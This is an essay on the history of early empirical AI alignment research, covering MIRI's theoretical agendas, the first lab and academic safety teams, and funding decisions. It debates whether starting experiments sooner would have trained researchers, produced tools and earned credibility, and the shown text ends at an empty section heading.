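# Trained researchers, tools and standing with machine learning as benefits of early empirical AI safety work

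## What early empirical safety work was, and what starting sooner would have meant

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including systems that become more capable than those people. It developed as a small field outside the main AI institutions. Through much of the 2010s, its best-known group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI worked mostly on mathematics and philosophy and rarely touched neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The field's shift from mainly theoretical to mainly experimental work came late, mostly after 2018.

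Some researchers think the delay in starting empirical safety work was harmful. Even if early experiments had found nothing lasting, they would have trained people, produced tools and gotten machine learning researchers to listen. Whether this view is right depends a good deal on who should have started sooner and what they should have worked on.

### Theory, experiment and what they leave behind

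A theoretical alignment project tries to answer a question about reasoning or goals by using definitions and proofs. MIRI's work on logical induction is a typical case. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it is little help in estimating the odds that an unproved mathematical statement is true. MIRI's researchers wrote down a procedure that assigns sensible odds in principle. Its purpose was to reduce confusion about what good reasoning is, and nobody was going to use it in a product. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member quoted in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), said the work involved "no practical engineering at all".

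"Early empirical work" here means experiments on neural networks done for the sake of safety before about 2019. In these experiments, researchers train a system and observe what it does. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two short clips of a simulated agent looked better, and trained the agent on a reward learned from the answers.

The direct result of such an experiment is a measurement or a method, which may become outdated when the next kind of AI system arrives. The people who ran it also keep their human capital, the skills and experience they carry from one project to the next, which becomes outdated more slowly. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues and by doing the work, and which papers do not convey. An example is knowing how to tell, when a training run fails, whether the idea was bad or the code had a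 bug. The experiment may also produce software that others can reuse. It can also earn the researchers standing, or credibility, the respect that makes machine learning researchers and managers at AI companies listen to them. An experiment can bring some of these benefits without the others. A researcher who runs one in secret still learns from it, but earns no standing with outsiders, and nobody else gets the code.

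### MIRI from 2012 to 2020

In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of machine learning moved to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. MIRI was working on other problems. One of its results from late that year concerned how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. From 2013 technical progress on alignment was the institute's primary goal, and in 2014 it published a research agenda called agent foundations, which covered mathematical and philosophical work on idealised reasoning agents. The problems included how a reasoner can model a world that is larger than it is and contains it, how it can reason about itself, and how it can avoid having parts that work at cross purposes. In the abstract, reposted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda link*, MIRI argued that theory done now would make aligned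 systems easier to design later. It did not expect the theorems to specify what engineers should build. Its favourite comparison was with people trying to reach the Moon before anyone had worked out Newtonian mechanics.

The first move towards machine learning came in May 2016, when MIRI (2016) announced that half its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend at least a year working mostly on a new question: what if techniques like those in use at the time produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reasons as well as humans in all areas? A MIRI staff comment under *MIRI update and fundraising case* described this as planning for a pessimistic scenario in which little time was left and the technology was no more principled than deep learning. The resulting paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues,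 2016), surveyed eight research areas, centred on the difficulties of choosing the right objective for a system and keeping the system safe when the objective is slightly wrong.

MIRI's agenda was theoretical, although its problems can look experimental. One of the eight concerned a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty scenes only on sunny ones. When shown a tank in sunshine, it should detect that its training does not settle the answer, and ask for clarification. An experimenter would build the classifier and count its mistakes, whereas MIRI wanted realistic statistical bounds on the error rate before anyone deployed such a system. MIRI's strategy update that August, also MIRI (2016), gave the goal as "formal models and theoretical tools". MIRI was already thinking about recruits and standing, since the same update listed the potential to draw machine learning researchers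 into alignment among the reasons for the agenda.

MIRI's machine learning agenda did not last. Each year MIRI scored its own progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). In the 2016 scores, reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, error tolerance and value specification, which covered most of the machine learning work, received 1 and 2. Nate Soares, who ran the institute, had predicted 3 for both. Logical uncertainty, an agent foundations topic, scored 5. By the middle of 2017 LaVictoire and Taylor had left and four other full-time researchers had joined, according to a MIRI newsletter carried by the Future of Life Institute. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) calls the machine learning work "less obviously tractable" than the rest and says its researchers left on good terms. In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, an outside reviewer recalls thinking the 2016 pivot was a mistake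 when MIRI announced it, but concludes from the published papers that MIRI did not pivot much.

Meanwhile, MIRI's senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had supposed. In 2017 they began private exploratory research and looked for software engineers to help. MIRI's 2018 update describes the work in general terms. The team was building software to test its intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic. The team hoped to find new foundations for optimisation that could replace gradient descent, the series of small corrections by which neural networks learn. MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them.

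MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) records that by the end of 2020 Soares judged this project to have "largely failed". Soares could not tell whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame. MIRI did not turn to neural networks in response, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most of what others were trying.

### Why MIRI chose as it did

MIRI doubted that anyone could align deep learning systems. It wrote in 2018 that even after large improvements in the robustness of existing systems, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". Part of its argument was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but the brains it produced pursue things that were only correlated with spreading genes, which is why people invented birth control. Training a system heavily towards one goal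 might likewise produce a system with other goals. If so, researchers should look for a different way of building AI, and experiments on current networks would be irrelevant.

MIRI staff have since described this as a bet they expected to lose but thought worth making given the stakes. They also acknowledge that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had not expected neural networks to be the approach that mastered games such as Go. Critics sometimes confuse this mistaken forecast with the judgement that deep networks are too opaque to align, which is not refuted by the networks becoming powerful.

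MIRI chose secrecy because it could not predict which insights might advance capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do what people want), and because its researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. It acknowledged drawbacks, including more difficulty attracting and judging new researchers. It also dropped field-building as a goal, reasoning that outreach and influence already made up a large majority of the world's safety-motivated research.

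In late 2021 a critic accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work. Rob Bensinger, who had long handled its research communications, replied that MIRI had always been eager to run software experiments when they could test something important. He said it had announced four and a half years earlier that it was moving substantial resources out of agent foundations, and had since worked mainly on experiments. His correction is fair, though MIRI's 2018 update still listed agent foundations as a major focus. But by its own account MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks, and hardly anyone outside could see what it had built. Its work was therefore experimental but not early empirical work in the sense used here, and it could train MIRI's staff without doing much for their standing.

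In the same exchange, Bensinger also conceded that MIRI would expect to learn less than other alignment researchers from almost any given machine learning experiment. Its people trusted their own models enough to think they could predict many results in advance, and they often doubted that the results they couldn't predict would carry over to AGI. MIRI would therefore have been acting against its own best judgement if it had taken up neural networks in 2014, so imagining that it did so means imagining that it held different beliefs.

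### The groups that were not late

Elsewhere, people with machine learning backgrounds were starting to work on safety by 2016 and 2017. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with seven other academics from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch it (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*).

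DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into a safety group. Business Insider could not establish when the group was founded, but Leike was there by February 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI February 2017 newsletter* (2017). Later that year, the lab's researchers published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. OpenAI was founded in 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Paul Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the foundations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements.

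AI safety was a small field in the mid-2010s. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts its spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with $10.5 million forecast for 2017. Headcounts are less complete. MIRI called three people "half the team" in May 2016, which implies about six researchers, and its plan that August named eleven people across both agendas, some of whom had yet to start. Adding Russell's eight academics, most of whom had plenty of other research to do, DeepMind's three recruits and Christiano brings the total to a little over twenty. This is a minimum, since it leaves out students, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the rest of OpenAI's safety staff. For comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) cites an estimate of about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022. Its newer model uses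 each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it can't show how large the field was in the 2010s.

The criticism that empirical work started too late therefore applies to MIRI and the circle around it, but not to Berkeley, DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers there never had to turn from theory to experiment, but there were too few of them. MIRI's choice looked like the whole field's because its agenda was still, as AI Impacts observed at the time, the largest coherent research project in technical safety.

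### Three versions of starting sooner

The counterfactual gain from an earlier start, meaning what it would have added beyond what happened anyway, differs according to who makes it.

In the MIRI version, the institute and its circle take up neural network experiments around 2014. This version gains the most time, starting four years or more before the late turn, but it depends on very few people. MIRI's budget for 2015 was $1.65 million, and by its own account it then knew how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", so it would have had to hire or retrain people. The 2016 agenda is the closest thing to a test of this version, but it is a poor test because three people spent about a year on work that was mostly theory. Its low scores are weak evidence of how much experiments would have helped the people running them.

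In the funder version, donors between 2015 and 2018 back more machine learning academics, who already had skills, standing and students to train. AI Impacts urged something similar in early 2017. It wanted more principal investigators, academics who run their own research groups, to take forward "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 agenda from Google and OpenAI researchers. Russell thought the Berkeley center could eventually spend about $7 million a year, but the grant came to $1.1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to offer substantial support soon. Open Philanthropy's case for the grant was largely about indirect benefits: more researchers taking up the subject, and a settled place for safety within machine learning. The argument for such benefits is therefore not purely hindsight, since a funder acted on it in 2016.

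In the lab version, the first safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI would have been larger, and their researchers would have worked beside the people building the most advanced systems. (A lab here is a company that builds the most capable AI models, though OpenAI was then a nonprofit.) Outsiders also had some influence. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years that put the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board, where he expected to encourage alignment research. The foundation hoped for more legitimacy for safety work and better careers in it. One year of the grant, $10 million, nearly equalled AI Impacts' forecast of spending across the whole safety field in 2017, but it was general support for an organisation that put most of its effort into advancing AI. Even a modest share of that $10 million, reserved for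 safety staff, could have paid for more experimenters than MIRI had researchers.

An objection to one version of starting sooner may not apply to another. If MIRI's mathematicians would have made poor experimenters, that is no reason to have given Berkeley less money. The worry that safety teams help their employers build stronger AI faster applies most strongly to the labs, and much less to a few people at a nonprofit training small networks in 2014.

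## The case that trained people, tools and standing justify early experiments

The argument for starting sooner can be set out in five steps:

1. Running experiments on neural networks teaches skills that theoretical work does not.
2. Those skills, and the software and datasets that come with them, last longer than the findings.
3. People who have the skills train others.
4. Machine learning researchers listen to people whose results they recognise as results.
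5. So it pays to start early, even if the first findings turn out to be worthless.

The case depends mostly on the claim that trained people train others. Someone who took up experiments in 2014 may have brought several people into the field by 2020, some of whom have brought in others. Without this effect, that person would be just one more experienced researcher in 2020, and the field could have gained nearly as much by training somebody in 2018 on more relevant systems. The claim about standing depends less on training, since a good experiment might lead machine learning researchers to take the field seriously even if the people who ran it learned little.

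The list also leaves out what the same people would have gained by spending those years on theory or in an ordinary machine learning job. The benefits justify early experiments only if they exceed those gains.

Few people defend the argument in quite this form. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, have stated it most fully. Both also think the experiments they defend were worth doing for their results.

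### Skills that theory does not teach

In 2023 Christiano defended his years of work on RLHF partly by arguing that taking an idea from theory to practice builds expertise. He thinks this expertise will help people implement later alignment proposals, even ones very different from RLHF. He argues that a community that avoided any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, would run into large and predictable trouble when it finally had to build something.

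Christiano's example is his long-running disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thinks this judgement draws little on experience of getting things to work. He says some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers manage complexity by taking small steps and learning from each one. If he is right, a lack of practical experience harms theory as well as implementation, because it leads theorists to reject plans that would have worked. But the example depends on Christiano's own view of which plans would work, which is what he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

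Cohen and Levinthal (1990) came to a similar conclusion about companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, they argued that a company's research produces new knowledge and also builds the company's ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. They call this ability absorptive capacity and trace it to what people already know. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

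The idea suits alignment rather well. In the 2010s nearly all neural network research happened outside the alignment field, so being able to use that research was probably more useful to the field than any result of its own.

Cohen and Levinthal also describe a trap they call lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving area stops recognizing signs that the area has become important, so it sees no reason to start again. When it does notice, catching up costs more because it has less knowledge to build on. MIRI's mistaken forecast about neural networks and its later hope of replacing gradient descent look a little like lockout. But MIRI also had reasons for distrusting deep networks, so unfamiliarity explains at most part of its position.

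The same theory implies a limit on what an early start could have achieved. Learning carries over best to tasks similar to the ones people have practised, and little carries over if they stop before mastering a type of problem. MIRI's brief and mostly theoretical turn to machine learning might therefore have left its researchers with almost nothing useful.

Cohen and Levinthal think that hiring experts when they are needed only partly makes up for missing expertise, because new technical staff take a long time to become useful and need colleagues who understand both the subject and the organisation. This favours starting AI safety experiments early, but perhaps less than it would in industry. Their example is Bell Labs, whose researchers had to know the problems of a national telephone system. A newcomer to an alignment nonprofit with a dozen employees has much less to learn.

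### What lasts longer than a finding

In 2022 some safety researchers familiar with machine learning argued that people and tools outlast findings. New methods regularly replace old ones, they said, and hardly any language-processing technique from before 2018 still mattered. Someone worried about AI in the late 2000s could therefore not have invented a safety method still in use in 2022, but could have built datasets or recruited researchers. More people working on safety in 2009 would have meant many more professors working on it in 2022, each with students.

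They expected another upheaval in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, and warned that it could make the safety methods developed there obsolete. Several of the best-known early safety experiments used reinforcement learning in games and simulations. On this view, the value of those experiments had to lie mainly in the trained researchers, the tools and the standing with the machine learning field that they produced.

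Tools can last. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 image-recognition contest, is older than the methods that won the contest, and researchers were still testing new ideas on it ten years later. It lasted because progress on it predicted progress on many other tasks. But the same researchers doubted that this was true of some gridworlds, the kind of small test environment DeepMind had used. A test environment that leaves out too much of the real problem may not be used again after the paper that introduced it.

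Economists have gathered more systematic evidence on the lasting benefits of research. *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001) reviews statistical studies, surveys and case studies, and sorts the benefits into six kinds. Besides new knowledge, these include trained graduates, new instruments and methods, networks of contacts, and a greater capacity to solve problems. A later review, *The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007), reports that many studies rank recruiting skilled graduates as the most important way companies benefit from basic research. In a survey of large European companies, instruments came second among the outputs of public research.

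According to Martin and Tang's review, scientists who move into industry mostly bring ways of solving complex problems, and make less use of the latest theory in their subject. Defenders of early alignment experiments say roughly the same about researchers who moved from small networks to language models.

The economists studied whole countries, where much of the research was sound and a large economy had uses for the graduates, so their results don't show that research is worthwhile when its findings are worthless. Companies hire chemists partly because the chemistry they know is true. Martin and Tang also point out that nobody can say with much confidence what share of a benefit came from a given piece of research, and that case studies concentrate on successes. They also warn that judging research soon after it ends captures only the short-term benefits. This warning favours the early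 experimenters, since MIRI scored its machine learning work after about a year.

Cotra applied a similar idea to alignment papers in 2022, in an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka said he had gotten little from the work of Geoffrey Irving or Jan Leike, who had both run early safety experiments at the big labs, and asked for examples of how it had helped anyone. Cotra replied that readers like herself and Habryka should not expect to get much out of it, even if it was very valuable. She said that when a project is meant to build skill, tacit knowledge and infrastructure, the paper will disappoint anyone looking for a new picture of the whole problem. She compared it with a blog post about how a company developed its performance reviews. The post adds little to the theory of how employers can get employees to act in their interests, even though the reviews help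 the company run better.

The work she had in mind included getting AI systems to point out dangers in each other's output. She expected the early steps to look boring but thought labs should still take them, because later steps would build on them. She said she did not know how valuable the work was, since researchers might be developing the wrong techniques or making slow progress on the right ones.

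This is a good answer to Habryka, but it makes the claim harder to check. If a dull paper is no evidence against the work behind it, neither critics nor defenders can test the argument by reading papers. They have to look at what the researchers did next, who used their code and who hired them.

### How trained people multiply

Cotra had made a longer case in 2021, when she argued for one kind of experiment on large language models. Researchers would choose a task at which a model might already beat some group of people, such as giving health advice. They would then look for a way for those people, who could not fully check the model's answers, to train it to perform as well as it can. In one version, experts train a model to write code, and researchers test whether people who cannot program can find a procedure that gets equally good results.

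Cotra expected several benefits besides the findings. Researchers would learn practical skills, such as how to choose and train human raters, combine their judgements, and build software for collecting them. Funders and colleagues could tell more easily than with conceptual work whether a paper made progress, which would help junior researchers get better mentoring. The work could also absorb many newcomers, because several people could work under one lead researcher. As machine learning grew, perhaps 1% or 5% of all activity in the field could go into projects like these. Conventionally impressive results could also advance the careers and increase the influence of people worried about AI. Cotra thought this benefit could sway a decision about whether to do the work, but said she would not support the work purely as a career tool.

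She also argued that the value of adding one more person to a field rises at first as the field grows, then falls. When hardly anyone works on a subject, beginners have no mentors, experienced researchers have nobody to hire, and good results have no audience. In 2021 she thought empirical alignment work was still near the stage at which each new person made the next one more useful. If she was right, this was even more true in 2014, and the first few experimenters would have helped their successors in ways that did not show up in their own work.

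Other parts of Cotra's case give less support to the view that the field should have started in 2014. She guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and begin contributing. If most of the skills take a year to learn, a late start delays most workers by only about a year. The judgement needed to choose projects takes longer to develop, so the main reason to start early is to have more research leads, people experienced enough to choose projects and train others. Cotra also preferred work on large models to work on games and gridworlds, because she thought it more likely to carry over to more capable systems. In 2014 there were no such models, and small artificial settings were much of what a safety experimenter could have used.

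A simple formula shows how much depends on training others. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose *n* people learn to run safety experiments early, and a share *a* of them would have learned anyway. Each person trains *g* new people a year, and a fraction *d* leave each year or let their skills go stale. The group then grows at the rate *g* − *d*, and the number of extra researchers after *T* years is

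*n*(1 − *a*)e^((*g* − *d*)*T*)

If ten people are trained but half would have learned anyway, five are additional. With *d* = 0.15, if each person trains someone new about every three years (*g* = 0.30), there are about 12 extra researchers after six years (5 × e^0.9). If each trains someone only every ten years (*g* = 0.10), there are about 4 (5 × e^−0.3).

| New people trained per researcher per year (*g*) | Extra after 1 year | Extra after 6 years | Extra after 12 years |
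|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 30.2 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Whether it is better to train researchers early depends on the sign of *g* − *d*. If researchers train successors faster than they leave, each year of head start adds more than the last. If they leave faster, the field would do better to train the same ten people later. With *g* at 0.10, training them one year before they are needed yields 4.8 extra researchers, and six years before yields 3.7. The group trained earlier would have done six years of work by then, but the argument assumes that the findings from that work were worthless.

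The formula overstates the benefit of starting early in at least one way, because it accounts for people who would have learned anyway only among the original ten. If half of the people those ten train would also have learned from somebody else, the useful part of *g* falls from 0.30 to 0.15. That equals *d*, so the gain stays at five researchers however long one waits. Growth at a constant rate also requires someone to pay for all the new researchers, and the field had little money.

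The value of *g* would also have varied widely from person to person. A professor who graduates a student in AI safety every two years has a *g* of 0.5 from that alone, while a researcher at a small institute who keeps results private may train nobody. So if the aim was to increase the number of trained people, backing more academics around 2016 seems much better than turning MIRI's mathematicians into experimenters.

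### Results that outsiders recognise

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky observed that few staff at organisations concerned with AI risk had substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. He also thought that the machine learning profession gave its members little incentive to engage with AI risk.

Christiano's account of his own work suggests how experiments could change this. Before 2017, he says, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on people's judgements was impractical because the judgements cost too much, so they were not interested in the deeper ways it might fail. It is hard to interest anyone in the flaws of a method nobody has built, especially flaws nobody has seen. Once the basic method worked, people could study where it failed.

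The audience also affected how Christiano designed the research. He considered using feedback simulated by a program to show that a practical amount would be enough. His manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to feedback from real people would be more compelling.

Standing can spread further than skill, since a well-known result can help other safety researchers get a hearing even if they had no part in it. But gaining standing is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first findings could be worthless, because machine learning researchers do not respect people for results they consider worthless. The findings might have no lasting value for safety, but they must impress experts at the time. An early programme of weak experiments could have trained people and still left the field with less credibility than it started with.

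Funders also find some kinds of work easier to judge than others. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the foundation gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it was not convinced by the institute's approach and struggled to evaluate the technical quality of its research. This supports Cotra's point that conceptual work is hard to assess. But in 2017 the foundation granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, so MIRI was able to get funding despite a shortage of results that outsiders could recognise.

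### Estimates in research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has tried to quantify such benefits. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, roughly a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on making AI systems robust to deliberate attack. Work counts for more if the Center considers the topic more relevant or if the researcher is more able, and a professor counts as ten scientists. The Center estimates how many of these years a programme adds beyond what the participants would have done without it.

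| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a leading machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest on trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One talented scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One talented PhD student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

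(Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network, and that a particular input sets off.)

The Center estimates that a social event for professors is about 170 times as cost-effective as funding a scientist. If these figures are even roughly right, someone who wanted more safety researchers would have done far better to hold such an event than to pay for experiments. Most of the difference comes from the event's low price, about $15 per guest, and from a guess that guests' research will shift very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. Small changes in that guess would change the result a great deal. The Center presents the figures as a starting point for discussion.

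They also leave out any skills or inclination to continue that a year of experiments might produce, because the Center assumes that the benefits of funding a scientist or student stop when the funding does. If one in five funded scientists instead continued the same work for another ten years, this would add 0.2 × 10 × 84, or about 170, research years before any discount for time. The total would triple to about 500 per million dollars, which is better than the prize contest but still far behind the workshop.

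The comparison is somewhat unfair to experiments, because the events mostly redirect people who already know machine learning and don't teach practical skills, such as working out why a training run failed. In 2014 there were also very few safety researchers for a professor to meet at an event. Still, the estimates show that experiments were not the only way to get more people into the field, and may have been an expensive one.

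The Center's estimate of the benefits of its events fell about fourteenfold when it allowed for people leaving AI research, changes in their productivity with age, and a lower value for research done later. A drop this large would correspond to a high *d* in the formula above.

### What funders had already counted

Funders made at least two grants with these benefits in mind, including Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Berkeley, although critics might say the benefits were neglected at the time.

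In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a grant competition for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Kumar (2015) announced the winners in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* and described a new branch of AI research that was beginning to take off. The competition awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly for the competition's less tangible benefits. It thought this was the first call for proposals aimed explicitly at mainstream academics working on AI safety, and it worried that talented applicants would lose interest in the subject if their proposals were rejected.

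Karnofsky came close to stating the whole argument in 2016, when he wrote that the foundation might help increase the number of technically trained people thinking about AI risk, which could matter "even if the work done in the short term does not prove essential".

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) calls the 2015 grant "primarily aimed at helping grow and develop the field". It lists greater perceived legitimacy for safety research among the likely benefits, and reports that the competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. But Open Philanthropy judged that its own money had probably added little to these benefits, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. It had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. In the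 formula, this means a high value of *a*.

The clearest example of this reasoning is a grant Open Philanthropy made in July 2017. The foundation's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes the grant, which gave $2.4 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues in Montreal. One of the foundation's two main aims in AI was to increase the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks well. Many of the most talented young researchers passed through Bengio's lab, so the foundation thought him unusually well placed to train them. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about his research plans, but the foundation was not especially concerned. It was paying largely for people and leadership, so it accepted that the plans might be wrong and left him free to change them.

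The word "neglected" describes MIRI, which dropped field-building as a goal, better than it describes how these funders reasoned. It also partly fits experiments on neural networks. The 2015 competition also paid for work on economics, law and autonomous weapons, and Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that the modest grants had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. According to the 2017 review, many of the winning projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of a single graduate student.

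However, more money would not always have helped. Bengio told Open Philanthropy that his group could productively use an extra $400,000 a year for safety research, and the foundation gave him the full amount. In 2017, even one of the best deep learning groups in the world had too few people and projects ready to use more.

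## The case that these gains were small or would have come anyway

Someone could agree that early experiments train people, leave tools behind and earn respect, and still think the alignment field lost little by coming to them late. On this view, only gains that nobody else would have supplied count. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls this the replaceability argument and illustrates it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's real contribution is fewer than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job and performed operations too.

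80,000 Hours, which had promoted this argument, later partly retreated from it. It pointed out that an employer who loses its first choice may hire nobody, and that a runner-up who is hired will usually do the job less well and can no longer do something useful elsewhere. The argument shows that a person's real contribution is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, so the contribution could still be large. To conclude that the late turn to empirical work did little harm, a sceptic needs some reason to think that replacements for the missing experimenters were plentiful, quick to train or not needed until later.

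### Machine learning was already training people

In the 2010s, universities and companies trained far more machine learning researchers than the alignment field could have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) gives an expected attendance of 13,500 for that year's NeurIPS conference. A safety organisation that wanted experimenters could hire people whose training others had paid for.

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, went further and argued that many academics were already helping with safety without meaning to. If noise reliably breaks a system, for example, that is both a safety problem and an obstacle to making the system useful. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, then multiplied by the share of their work relevant to long-term safety:

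*R* = (*C* × *o* × *l*) + (*S* × *l*)

Here *C* is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and *S* is the share that goes into making present systems safe. A fraction *o* of capabilities work also helps make present systems safe, and a fraction *l* of the work on present safety also helps with far more capable systems.

Leech invited readers to supply their own values. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a count of research articles, suggests an *S* of about 2%, even with a very broad definition of AI safety. If *C* is 90%, *o* is 5% and *l* is 10%, then *R* is 0.65%, or 585 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and knew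 of 37 among them who worked on the subject full-time. Even with these fairly conservative inputs, academia's accidental contribution would be about as large as the dedicated field's.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people working on something else will rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the valuable work. With 100 dedicated researchers and the inputs above, that implies a discount of about 93% for the academics. Another commenter would not have been surprised by any discount between 10% and 98%, which makes the 585 academics equivalent to between 12 and 527 dedicated researchers. Shlegeris also noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant.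 Leech later judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Shlegeris's reply answers well the claim that academia was doing the field's research for it. It is weaker against the claim that academia was training the field's recruits, because someone who studied robustness for other reasons can start paying attention to alignment when they join a safety team. The second claim depends on how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, and Leech admitted assuming that they transfer fairly well.

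Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety work over time and might eventually dwarf the dedicated field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3% of the total) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, so most of the growth came from outside the dedicated field.

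This is probably the best evidence that people would have come anyway, but most of them came late. The conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024, so a safety team hiring in 2019 could not have drawn on these newcomers. A count of papers also can't show how many newcomers would have taken up the subject if nobody had worked on it before.

### Retraining is quick

Cotra's guess that a strong software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months also suggests that little was lost. Some people in this period moved even faster. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who left a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years to finish, prepared for about six weeks to apply to OpenAI, and got a job there as an engineer.

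Ziegler had already started a PhD in the subject, though, so six weeks is not how long it takes to learn from scratch. Cotra's guess also assumed that the engineer joins an organisation set up to take newcomers and works under a lead researcher who makes sure the project is worth doing. The engineer's work is mostly programming, dealing with paid raters and solving problems by common sense. In 2021 she thought the small number of organisations offering such jobs was a big bottleneck.

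Research leads cannot retrain in a year, because they find out slowly whether they chose well. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls planning in 2017 to finish a version of RLHF for language models by the middle of 2018 and to prototype something more ambitious by the end of that year. He says both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. It took him years to discover this mistake even though he was one of the most experienced people in the field, and someone who has never seen a project through has had no chance to make such a mistake and learn from it.

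How much time a late start loses therefore depends on which kind of person is in short supply. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has five leads and each can direct four engineers. The field can then use only twenty engineers, and retraining more achieves nothing until somebody becomes the sixth lead. If becoming a lead takes six years, starting in 2018 instead of 2014 delays the sixth lead from 2020 to 2024. If experienced leads are easy to hire, the field loses only the year or so that engineers need to retrain.

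The dispute is about how scarce leads were, so Cotra's guess does not settle it. Leech thought the dedicated field had too few people able to guide and train juniors, and that academia, with its many senior researchers, was much better placed to do so. Shlegeris doubted that senior academics could make up the shortage. His impression was that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers who didn't have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. If he was right, machine learning departments could supply plenty of engineers but few leads.

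### Waiting was cheap

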